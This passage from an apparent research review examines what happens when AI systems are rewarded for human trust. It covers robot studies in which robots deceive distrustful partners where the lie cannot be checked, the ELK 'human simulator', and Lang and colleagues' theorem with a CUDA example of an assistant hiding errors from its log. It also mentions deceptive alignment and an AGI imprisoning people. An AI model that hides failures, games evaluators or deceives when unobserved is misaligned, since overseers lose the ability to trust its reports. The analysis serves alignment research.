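Here $R_m(k)$ is the mission score at site $k$, and $\lambda(k)$ is a bonus that the robot receives only if its advice there increases trust. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and almost nothing at the last, so the robot gains most from building trust early. When several sites remained to be searched, it now gave honest advice in most situations, even to people whose trust was slightly below half. At the last site, it still reversed its advice to people who distrusted it.

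The table shows average results over 10,000 missions with an accurate robot and people whose trust started at 0.33. Scores are negative because they are sums of penalties, so a score closer to zero is better.

| | Score if people do the opposite | Score if people ignore advice | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot expects defiance, no bonus | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Robot expects defiance, trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
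| Robot expects to be ignored, no bonus | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

If people really did the opposite, the bonus lowered the team's score by 65 points, or about 8%, and left trust barely above where it started. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus lowered the score by only 3 points, from −798 to −801, and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

The last row weakens the case for the bonus. A robot that did not assume defiance was honest without any reward for trust, and it ended up more trusted. If people tend to ignore advice they distrust, correcting the robot's assumption works better than rewarding it for trust. Guo and colleagues cite research on reverse psychology between people, but their study had no participants, so it cannot show which assumption fits people working with robots.

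The bonus also never depended on anyone's attitude, because the robot received it whenever its recommendation matched what the team found at the site. In this model, the robot gains trust by being right, so rewarding one rewards the other. Real people can also come to trust a robot because of its manner, and then rewarding trust is no longer the same as rewarding accuracy.

Guo and colleagues had chosen the size of the bonus by hand. In a follow-up, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, worked out how to limit what such a reward costs the team. They assign a value $\Phi$ to each state of trust and pay the robot for the change at each step:

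$$\gamma\,\Phi(\text{new state})-\Phi(\text{old state})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, set at 0.9, makes later points count for less. Adding up the discounted trust rewards over $N$ steps cancels the intermediate values of $\Phi$, leaving $\gamma^N\Phi(\text{final})-\Phi(\text{start})$. The robot therefore can't gain from losing trust and winning it back, and the designer can cap the loss on the task by limiting how much $\Phi$ can vary at the end. In simulation, a higher cap made the robot honest in more situations.

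With a high cap, the robot could also expect more total reward from people who distrusted it, apparently because it had more trust to gain from them. This robot had to work with whoever it was given, but one that could choose its users would have a reason to prefer those who distrusted it. The same method could instead reward the robot for moving trust towards a chosen level, as calibration requires.

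### Deception that nobody can check

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, studied the same trick in a simulated game of Cheat. A player lays cards face down and says what they are, and an opponent who suspects a lie can challenge the player and turn the cards over. In this version, a robot advises a simulated human partner on whether to challenge. The partner doesn't know that the robot has correct information about whether the opponent is lying.

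ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. The robot uses its record of right and wrong advice to estimate how reliable its partner thinks it is. Besides its reward for winning at cards, it gets a reward for trust, but only while the estimate is below half, when it has the most incentive to reverse its advice. Yu and colleagues compared this robot with one rewarded only for winning at cards and another that always received the trust reward.

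| Reward | Partner's accuracy overall | Accuracy at low trust | Reversals when opponent cheats | Reversals when opponent is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 74% | 73% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Cards and trust | 68% | 54% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Cards, and trust when it is low | 63% | 42% | 192 | 1,468 |

Accuracy is how often the partner judged the opponent's move correctly. A reversal is a case where the robot gave a distrustful partner false advice and the partner, by defying the advice, did what served the robot's goal.

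Successful reversals fell by more than half in total, from 3,938 to 1,660. But the two kinds of reversal differ in whether the partner can find out. If the opponent is cheating, the robot advises against a challenge, the partner challenges anyway, and the cards reveal that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest, the robot advises a challenge, the partner declines, and the cards stay face down. The ToP-ToM robot almost stopped the first kind and did about three times as much of the second. (These are raw counts, and the robots may not have had equal opportunities for each.)

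Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and team performance. The result is poor evidence that rewarding trust produces honesty, because the robot continued to deceive its partner where doing so could not reduce the partner's trust. The partner also did badly. At low trust, accuracy was 42% with the ToP-ToM robot, compared with 53% with random advice.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* found that a self-driving car could earn drivers' trust without deceiving them, but that drivers then exploited it. In a driving simulator, 30 people encountered three versions of the car 20 times each as it tried to merge into their lane. The version designed only for trust moved predictably and signalled that it would give way. Its median trust rating was 5 out of 7, compared with 2 for a version designed only to influence drivers and 3 for one that switched between the two approaches.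 But over the repeated merges with the version designed only for trust, drivers increasingly drove on instead of letting it in.

### Trust as the only goal

The broad version drops the separate task. janhkirchner, the online name of a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, developed it with a colleague at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. They imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its goal would be to maximise the total trust that human adults can be expected to have in it over time. They called it a trust-maximiser.

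The concern is that an AGI with almost any goal would find power useful, and that deceiving people would often be the easiest way to get it. People who deceive others usually need trust only until they get what they want. A scammer needs it until the money arrives, and a politician may need it until the election. An AGI built to maximise trust has no further aim for which it would sacrifice that trust. If people caught it lying, it would lose the trust it was built to gain, and the longer a lie has to last, the more chances people have to discover it.

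The proposers do not claim that honesty is always the better strategy. Whether it is depends on how quickly each strategy gains trust, how high trust can go, how likely exposure is and how much trust returns afterwards. The AGI could change some of these conditions. It might support education and law enforcement or fight disinformation, which would make honesty more advantageous. It might also get better at lying, and the proposers concede that deception gets easier as a system becomes more intelligent, whereas honesty requires no special skill.

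The choice also depends on how heavily the goal discounts future trust. Suppose an honest system earns 0.6 units of trust every year. A deceptive one earns 0.9 a year until somebody exposes it, then nothing. If each year counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the year before, and the yearly chance of exposure is $p$, the totals are:

$$\text{honest}=\frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{deceptive}=\frac{0.9}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

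With a 10% yearly chance of exposure, a system that values each year half as much as the one before ($\gamma=0.5$) does better by lying, by 1.64 to 1.2. At $\gamma=0.9$, honesty does better, by 6 to 4.7. If the chance of exposure falls to 1%, lying does better again at $\gamma=0.9$, by 8.3 to 6. At $\gamma=0.99$, honesty still does better with a 1% chance of exposure, but not with a 0.1% chance. Patience favours honesty only while people have a real chance of catching the lie, and that chance shrinks as the system gets better at lying.

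An extremely patient AGI poses a different danger. The proposers point out that it might imprison everyone alive today to prevent a war that could destroy humanity, expecting later generations to be grateful, and that it could do this without lying. Discounting the future protects people living now, but it also makes quick, dishonest gains more attractive. The designer has to handle both problems with one number, the discount rate, and the proposers do not suggest a value for it.

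### Whether honesty is what earns trust

The argument also assumes that people's trust responds to honesty, and some evidence from robotics supports this. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot shared a collection task with a human supervisor. The fitted model suggested that the robot could raise the supervisor's trust by asking for help when the task was hard, so robots may benefit from admitting their limits.

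Other results fit less well with the proposers' description of trust as slow to grow and easy to destroy. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), failure caused trust to drop sharply, but success also raised it quickly, and optimistic participants tended to forgive a single error. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for a delivery robot to respond to its failures. Long explanations were best at repairing trust, but denial was best at preventing its loss. A system rewarded for trust in that setting would benefit from using both. These experiments are much shorter than the lifetime of trust the proposers have in mind, so they don't show whether denial would keep working.

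### Objections and replies

The main objection from readers who discussed the proposal online was that trust is hard to measure. If the AGI's reward came from surveys, it could bribe or threaten people into giving favourable answers. The proposers had suggested combining several indicators, including how often people use the system and whether they follow its recommendations. But those two indicators measure reliance, which a system can also gain by leaving people with no alternative.

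One commenter imagined an AGI that wins trust quickly through lies and then kills everyone before they can change their minds. One of the proposers answered that dead people do not trust anything, so a goal that adds up trust over time would favour keeping humanity alive. That reply works against this scenario, and it depends only on how the proposers count trust. The proposer conceded that a system might get stuck on a bad strategy like this while it is still learning.

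One general objection was that a system can game any indicator. The proposers replied that gaming would undermine justified trust, so an honest trust-maximiser would avoid it. They also suggested excluding force, drugs and hypnosis by definition. Both replies rest on a definition of trust that already excludes deception. But a reward can depend only on what its indicators record, and if they also record false trust, the system can increase its reward by gaming them. The proposers admitted that they had left out the hard part. They also considered requiring the AGI always to be honest, but then its honesty would come from that requirement rather than from rewarding trust.

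Another worry was that the system might stay honest only until deception served it better. The proposer had acknowledged this possibility, comparing people facing a superhuman liar to a dog that cannot understand its master's tricks, but saw no clear motive for the switch. A commenter replied that the system would switch once it was confident it could game the measure. The proposer accepted the concern and again hoped for a sound definition of trust. Guo and colleagues' robot behaved similarly at the last site, where it had almost no trust reward left to protect.

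Being caught may also do a liar less harm than the proposer assumed. One commenter observed that people often stand by a political leader they have caught lying. The proposer replied that such followers may not believe what the leader says but still trust him to serve their interests, and that they would feel betrayed if he turned against them. This reply is plausible and needs no special definition of trust. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the followers see benevolence in the leader but not integrity. But the reply also weakens the case for honesty, because a system could keep that kind of trust while lying. The proposer answered that an honest trust-maximiser would have to earn both kinds, but this answer again depends on the system being honest.

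Commenters also asked whose trust the AGI should seek when groups want incompatible things, since one camp might love it and another fear it. The proposer thought that much division comes from fear, which a superintelligence might relieve, and gave the unity Germans felt after 1990 as an example. A commenter replied that many East Germans came to feel cheated, and that some goods, such as social status, are scarce by nature because one person can rise only if another falls. The proposer answered that people accept losing if they think the rules are fair, as footballers accept a referee. These replies rely on a hope about what a superintelligence could persuade people to accept, not on excluding deception by definition. The proposer agreed that the likely result was a benevolent dictatorship.

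One commenter suggested replacing trust with something measurable, such as how often the system's predictions come true. The proposer declined, because a light switch is reliable in that sense and the proposal was meant to capture the trust a child has in her mother. But Guo and colleagues used a reward of this kind, a bonus for recommendations that proved correct. They could use it because the team found out at every site whether there had been a threat.

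## The case that rewarding perceived trustworthiness teaches deception

On many tasks, unlike the one Guo and colleagues simulated, nobody learns the truth in time to base the reward on it. The reward then has to depend on what people believe about the system, which depends on what they can see. Alignment researchers argue that training will therefore improve what people see, whether or not anything else improves. The argument doesn't require the system to have bad intentions, and part of it predates modern AI, since people have always had reasons to fake trustworthiness to one another.

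### Signs that are cheap to fake

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta start *Trust in Signs* (2001) from the same gap between hidden qualities and visible cues that the Trustworthiness Assessment Model describes. They use the term krypta for hidden qualities, such as honesty, and manifesta for visible signs. Anyone deciding whether to trust a stranger must therefore also decide whether to trust the stranger's signs. Cook calls this the "secondary problem of trust" in *Trust in Society*, the book that contains the essay.

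*Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets* (Beckert, 2005) uses a small game to explain why signs of trustworthiness are a problem. If one person declines to trust another, both get 0. If she trusts him and he honours her trust, each gets 1. If he abuses it, she loses 1 and he gets 2. He benefits from being trusted whether or not he is honest, so honest and dishonest people both want to look trustworthy, and dishonest people gain more from it.

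Bacharach and Gambetta work out which signs to believe using signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed to explain hiring. An employer can learn something about applicants from a diploma only if good workers find it easier to earn than bad ones do. Similarly, a sign of trustworthiness is safe from mimicry only if showing it is worthwhile for trustworthy people but not for opportunists. In Beckert's game, a sign that lowers everybody's payoff by 0.5 is useless, because honest and dishonest people both profit from showing it. A sign that lowers an honest person's payoff by 0.5 and a dishonest person's by 2.5 would separate them.

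Beckert doubts that many signs in modern markets pass this test. Dishonest people may invest more in looking honest than honest people do, and then an observer can't tell them apart. As people learn which signs win trust, they also produce more of them, which makes each sign less informative.

Someone who fakes trustworthiness needs to know which signs the other person relies on. Con artists learn this by experience, and a language model learns something similar from RLHF, because the reward model captures which features of an answer raise people's ratings. A trust estimate adds information about how much a particular user trusts the system at that moment. The system can show a sign, check whether the estimate rises, and keep using the signs that raise it. Better estimates are as useful for winning undeserved trust as they are for correcting misplaced trust.

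A language model can also produce most of these signs, such as a confident tone, a tidy layout or a kind word, as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. A citation is harder to fake because few genuine medical guidelines support a wrong diagnosis, but that protects only readers who open the source.

### What approval pays for

Some invented numbers show how this could affect training. Suppose an AI system can give plain answers or polished ones, which sound surer and look more thorough but are no more likely to be right. Evaluators can't always check the facts, and they approve answers at these rates:

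| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 40% |
| Polished | 95% | 80% |

A system that is right half the time and answers plainly wins approval for 65% of its answers. If it polishes them, approval rises to 87.5%. If it instead becomes right 60% of the time, with no polish, approval rises only to 70%. Training that rewards approval therefore favours polish. To match the polished system's approval rate, the plain one would have to be right 95% of the time.

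Polish also weakens the incentive to become more accurate later. A 10-point gain in accuracy raises approval by 5 points for the plain system but only 1.5 for the polished one. Approval also becomes weaker evidence to the developer that an answer is correct. If a system is right half the time, 69% of its approved answers are correct when the answers are plain, compared with 54% when they are polished.

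Polish also adds the most approval where it does the most harm, raising approval by 40 points for a wrong answer and 5 for a correct one. A reliable sign of correctness would be worth showing only when the answer was right. If polishing took some effort, a system that could tell when it was probably wrong would do best to polish only those answers.

Suppose a second group of users, as large as the first, finds polish suspicious. They rate plain answers as the first group does, but approve only 85% of correct polished answers and 30% of wrong ones. With accuracy still at 50%, polishing every answer now earns 72.5% approval on average. A system that can tell the two groups apart, and polishes answers only for the first, earns about 76% without getting any more answers right.

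A weakness of the example is that approval still rewards accuracy, and answers that are both correct and polished do best. A system would learn polish instead of accuracy only if polish were easier to learn. This is plausible for hard questions, since one style works on every topic while accuracy requires knowing or working out each answer. When a system already knows the answer, rewarding approval may mostly encourage it to give that answer. The result also depends on how often evaluators approve polished wrong answers, which is a matter for experiments. If they approved only 45% of them, polish would raise overall approval to 70%, no more than the ten-point gain in accuracy did.

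### Goodhart's law

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people usually summarise by saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the measure is approval or trust, which the developer uses to stand for quality.

Evaluators can have good reason to prefer polished answers. Before a model is trained on their ratings, polished answers may be more accurate, because writers who take care over their prose often take care over their facts. If polished answers were right 80% of the time and plain ones 50%, an evaluator in a hurry would be sensible to prefer the polished ones. But the writer's care caused both the polish and the accuracy. Training can add the polish without the care, and an evaluator who still prefers polished answers then makes worse judgements than before.

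A milder version of the problem appears even when a system's answers don't change. Suppose a developer generates many answers and keeps those with the highest ratings. Some will be rated highly because they are good, and others because the evaluators made mistakes. If quality and mistakes are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally widely, an answer rated two points above average is typically only one point better than average. Selecting by ratings still improves quality, but by less than it raises ratings. Quality falls only if something that raises ratings also makes the answer worse, as when a system omits a warning that the user needed.

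Rewarding a system based on an estimate of trust adds another source of error, because the estimate is a proxy for the person's trust, which is itself a proxy for the system's trustworthiness. An estimate based on reliance, like the indicators proposed for the trust-maximiser, could rise while trust fell.

### A reporter that predicts what people will believe

If people can't see everything that matters, they can ask the system, which may have information they lack. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why training a system to answer such questions can run into the same problem.

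The SmartVault is a hypothetical automated building that guards a diamond. An AI system runs its machinery using a predictor, a model that forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

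The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second part of the model that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the right answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases people can't judge.

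At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports where it is, such as in the vault or in a robber's bag. The other, the human simulator, uses the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

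In easy cases, people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. When a plan is good enough to fool people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe because that is what people would believe.

Mistakes in the training data favour the simulator over the translator. If people mislabel 10 out of 1,000 cases, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 990. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives the example of a model that calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe and answers yes.

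Later work at the same centre considered a way to tell a simulator from a translator. A simulator's answers depend only on what people can observe, so they should vary less than a translator's, and a developer could reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter picks, more or less at random, one of the stories that fit the observations. Its answers would then vary without being any more honest.

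Christiano and colleagues write that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, so they don't claim that it would produce a simulator. They reject any training strategy for which they can describe a plausible failure. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a system is honest just because it answered checkable questions correctly, but it isn't evidence of how often such systems would mislead people.

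A trust-adaptive system also needs a part much like a human simulator, to predict what a person will conclude from what they can see. A system that corrects misplaced trust can use that prediction alongside a separate judgement of what is true. Problems arise when training rewards the prediction as if it were the truth.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turns the concern about what evaluators can't see into a theorem about RLHF. It assumes that the AI system has full information about its situation, while the person rating it sees only part of it. Examples include a chatbot that reads web pages its user never opens, and a programming assistant that works in the background and leaves a log.

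Let $s$ stand for everything that happens during a task, and $G(s)$ for its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only a record of $s$, considers what might have produced that record, and averages the values of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each seems. This average, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, is how good the events look. The chance that the evaluator prefers one record to another is found by applying $\sigma$, the same function that reward models use, to the difference between their $G_{\text{obs}}$ values.

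Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the $G$ the developer wanted. For any policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of what the policy does, and let $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ be how good that looks on average. Training produces a policy with a high $J_{\text{obs}}$, although the developer wants a high $J$.

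Lang and colleagues then measure two kinds of error. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the average amount by which events look better than they are, counting zero whenever they don't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the average amount by which events look worse than they are, counted the same way. From these they define two failures, each relative to some other policy used for comparison:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, so that people overestimate it more and it looks better.
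- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower $J$, so that people underestimate it less but it does a worse job.

Overjustification is honest but wasteful. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly meeting proving how much work he did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The theorem compares a policy $\pi^*$, which is truly the best but doesn't look the best, with a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, which looks the best but truly isn't. It states that $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. A short argument shows why. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the difference between the two errors:

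$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi)$$

$\pi_{\text{obs}}$ looks better than $\pi^*$ but performs worse, so the gap between apparent and actual performance must be wider for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. That can happen only if overestimation ($E^+$) rises or underestimation ($E^-$) falls. If $E^+$ rises, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has more overestimation and looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If $E^-$ falls, it has less underestimation and performs worse, which is overjustification.

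In one example, an assistant installs graphics software called CUDA while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried it, failed and hid the error.

Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 10 points, skipping it 0, a failure with an error message −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user won't know to fix it. The installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure.

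| | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 4.25 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1.5 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide its errors. The assistant would learn otherwise only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that silence about CUDA meant a hidden failure.

Too much suspicion causes the other failure. In a second example, the assistant installs a package called NumPy, and the normal log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. An evaluator who suspects that an empty log means the assistant skipped the job will teach it to print a long, detailed log, which the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues trained simple policies on the choices of a simulated evaluator for both examples. The policies changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and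 did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example.

The theorem assumes that the same events always leave the same record, that the evaluator chooses according to how good the records look, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy for the reward it learns. Real evaluators are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the resulting problems to be at least as bad. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator has fixed beliefs and doesn't know the assistant's policy. A perfectly rational evaluator who knew the policy would not be deceived. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knew that the assistant hid every error would read silence as failure and value hiding errors at 2 points, less than showing them.

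The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. It leaves open whether the policy that looks best will differ from the one that is best, and even when they differ, the result may be overjustification without deception. If one policy looks better than another but is worse, it follows almost by arithmetic that people misjudge the two differently. The theorem is more useful for prompting developers to ask what the system could do that evaluators would not see, and what evaluators assume when they see nothing.

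Knowing the evaluator's beliefs exactly is sometimes not enough to solve the problem. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was prepared to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices can't show how much each approach is worth.

The theorem also covers only part of what a chatbot does. Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on the system's actions, which excludes a system that tells people how well it did. They mention an AI asset manager that could assure its client that investments are growing when they aren't. A trust-adaptive assistant could also choose its assurances according to how much doubt it detects.

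### Guilt and compassion in a machine

People judge AI systems using habits they learned from judging one another, and Masotti argues in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that these habits mislead them. If your car breaks down on a deserted road and two strangers offer help, one with a warm smile and one with a blank face, you will probably trust the warm one. If a friend apologises in a flat voice for gossiping about you, you will probably doubt that she will stop. These reactions usually serve people well, because compassion normally comes with a wish to help, and guilt with a wish to do better.

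Chatbots readily produce the same signs. They respond with apparent compassion when a user describes a personal struggle, and with apparent guilt when told they have caused offence. Masotti calls the resulting misplaced trust the "Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap".

How much a sign tells us depends on how much more often it appears when the quality is present than when it is absent. Suppose 80% of people who will mend their ways look guilty when they apologise, compared with 20% of those who won't. If you start out thinking the chances are even, a guilty look should raise your estimate to 80%. Now suppose that a chatbot apologises just as warmly in 95% of cases, whether or not it will repeat the mistake. Its apology should leave your estimate at 50%, however sincere it sounds. (These figures are also invented.)

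There are two reasons to expect apologies from AI systems to be closer to the second case. First, many people get nervous when they lie, or find it hard to fake a feeling, and nothing suggests that language models have the same difficulty. Second, training on approval selects for apologies that people like, and usually nobody checks at that stage whether the system's behaviour improves afterwards.

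Masotti makes the stronger claim that most current AI systems are not trustworthy on any major philosophical account of trust, partly because they lack the right kind of emotions and can't act for the right reasons. The argument about evidence does not depend on this claim. It requires only that the sign appear about as often without the quality as with it, which a researcher could test by checking whether chatbots repeat mistakes less often after they apologise.

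Even if the argument is right, some humanlike signs can still be useful. An assistant's confidence can be good evidence if someone has measured how often the assistant is right when it sounds sure. By running an AI system on thousands of test cases or studying its internal calculations, developers can also learn things about it that they could never learn about a person. But a user who hears a warm apology has neither kind of evidence.

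### Whether any of this needs intent

Such behaviour can be called deception in the broad sense biologists use, which doesn't require a wish to fool anyone. Many harmless hoverflies have stripes like a wasp's, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps avoid these flies too. The stripes evolved because flies with more convincing ones survived more often and left more offspring. *Deception as mimicry* treats deception as a form of mimicry and applies the idea across nature, including other animals and perhaps even plants and bacteria.

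Training on approval can work in the same way. A language model varies its answers, evaluators prefer the polished ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. This process is enough to explain the approval example. It also explains the CUDA assistant, if the assistant sometimes tries hiding errors and gets better ratings when it does. Lang and colleagues base their definition of deceptive inflation on a philosophical account of deception, but the formal version compares two averages and includes nothing about what the system wants.

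Selection can also produce behaviour that looks calculated. If reassurance raises ratings from doubtful users but not from confident ones, training can teach a system to reassure only the doubtful. The system needs a way to tell the two groups apart, which a trust estimate would provide, but it doesn't need a plan. A human simulator also needs a model of what people will conclude, but it doesn't have to aim to mislead them, because it gives the answer they expect whether or not it is true.

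A system needs intent, or something that works like it, to deceive in ways that training never rewarded. It might recognise a new kind of inspection and invent a new way to pass it, or it might behave well throughout training because it expects more freedom afterwards. Researchers call the second possibility deceptive alignment. Lang and colleagues mention it as a separate source of deception, but their theorem provides no evidence for it.

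A false impression does the user the same harm whether it comes from a habit that training selected or from a system that plans around the evaluator, but the difference affects what a developer can do. A selected habit should appear mostly in situations like those in which it earned approval, so testers have a fair chance of finding it by comparing how the system behaves when evaluators can and cannot see the result. A system that plans around the evaluator could also adapt to the testers.

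### What changes when people can check

The argument is weakest where evaluators can find out what happened. In the setting that Lang and colleagues describe, if evaluators see everything, $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$, both errors are zero, and ratings favour the right policy. In signalling theory's terms, checking makes a sign of quality harder to produce for a system that lacks the quality.

Checking only some answers can help a good deal. Suppose evaluators in the earlier example, with its invented approval rates, check a random 20% of answers, approving every correct one they check and rejecting every wrong one. Ten more percentage points of accuracy then raise a polished system's approval by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without checks. But the polished system with 50% accuracy still gets more approval than the plain one with 60% unless evaluators check at least about 64% of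 answers. If a system gains 1 point for each approval and loses 3 for each wrong answer that evaluators catch, the plain system overtakes the polished one when they check about 30%.

Research on human impostors also suggests that checks don't have to be perfect. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models a contest in which people decide whether to pose as something they aren't, while their targets decide how hard to look for them. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry can remain rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide. The amount of mimicry in the model depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on how much the mimics want to succeed. This is encouraging for AI systems only if evaluators keep caring about catching deception, and an evaluator who has seen a long run of good answers has less reason to keep checking.

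The system must also be unable to predict the checks. The card-playing robot that Yu and colleagues studied mostly stopped lying when the cards would reveal the lie, and lied more when they would stay face down.

Some checks only give the evaluator more evidence that a system could fake. The SmartVault's camera was itself meant to show whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool them all. Programming tests have a similar weakness, since a system can write code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs.

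Checking also works better for ability than for benevolence or integrity. A record of correct diagnoses is good evidence that an assistant can diagnose, but little evidence of what it would do if a false answer earned a higher reward and nobody was going to check. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), in *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, faced a similar problem when designing AI systems that judge how trustworthy their human teammates are. Their main obstacle was that they had no correct answers to compare the judgements with, and even people's ratings of their own trustworthiness could be wrong.

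## How accurately machines can read human trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers can't observe it directly. They check a machine's estimates of trust against something they can record, such as a rating or a decision, and treat that as the correct answer. A detector reported as 80% accurate matches the recorded rating or decision 80% of the time.

The possible benefits and risks of trust estimates both depend partly on their accuracy. A system can't correct misplaced trust that it fails to detect, and it can't reserve reassurance for doubtful users unless it can identify them.

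Researchers usually test a detector by cross-validation. They split the data into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If one person's data end up in several parts, the test measures how well the detector works on people whose data helped to train it. Most people who use a commercial product will not have contributed training data, and the detector may be less accurate for them unless it first collects data from each one.

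### Brain waves and sweat

Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, tried to detect trust from bodily signals. Participants wore an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and electrodes on two fingers to measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so with arousal. In a simple computer task, each participant drove a simulated car whose sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road. After each report, they pressed "trust" or "distrust" and then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The sensor was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

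Akash and colleagues analysed data from 45 people. They cut the time between each report and the participant's response into overlapping one-second pieces, about 129 per person, and trained a classifier to sort the pieces into trust and distrust. They labelled every piece from the reliable sensor's block as trust and every piece from the faulty sensor's block as distrust, whichever button the participant had pressed. To justify this, they ran the task online with 581 people, who on average trusted the reliable sensor and distrusted the faulty one.

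One study compared two ways of choosing which signals to use. A general model used the same 12 measurements for everybody and was right 71% of the time on average. A customised model used a separate set for each person, usually four or five measurements, and was right 79% of the time. Guessing would have been right a little over half the time. Results varied a lot between people, and for some the general model was barely more accurate than guessing.

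Neither figure shows how accurate the detector would be for someone whose data it had not been trained on. Even the general model used a separate classifier for each participant, trained on that person's own data. Only the list of measurements was the same for everyone. Akash and colleagues chose the list using 33 participants and then tested it on the other 12, for whom accuracy was 73%. This is good evidence that similar signals matter for different people, but each of the 12 still had to supply training data.

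The customised model's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the measurements that best classified each person's data and then reported accuracy on the same data. Both models also benefited because the pieces overlapped and the researchers divided them at random, so the same half second of brain activity could appear in both the training data and the test data.

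More seriously, the classifiers may not have detected trust at all. Each participant used the reliable sensor in one block and the faulty one in another, so a classifier could have told the blocks apart partly by anything that changed during the session, such as tiredness. Akash and colleagues reversed the order for some participants, but that doesn't solve the problem when each classifier learns from one person's data. An unpredictable sensor also makes the task harder, and earlier research they cite links several of the most useful signals to mental workload, anxiety and difficult decisions. A classifier that detects strain would therefore appear to detect trust in this experiment, but would fail with a trusting user who is stressed for another reason.

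The general model also missed trust more often than distrust. Among the 12 people, it correctly classified 79% of the distrust pieces but only 65% of the trust pieces. Akash and colleagues think that missing trust does little harm, because the system's goal would be to increase trust. But it could do a good deal of harm in a system meant to calibrate trust, because the system would reassure people who already trust it, perhaps too much.

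### Drivers' eyes and heartbeats

Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, used people's own ratings as the true measure of their trust. Students played Tetris in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. When there was a hazard, the car asked them to take over. Every 25 seconds they rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10. The researchers recorded skin conductance, heart rate and where the drivers looked.

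Trust averaged 5.6 among drivers whose car missed four of eight hazards, compared with 8.0 among drivers whose car made no mistakes. A third group had four false alarms, which hardly affected their trust, so the researchers excluded that group from the prediction model. This left 37 of the 59 drivers with usable data.

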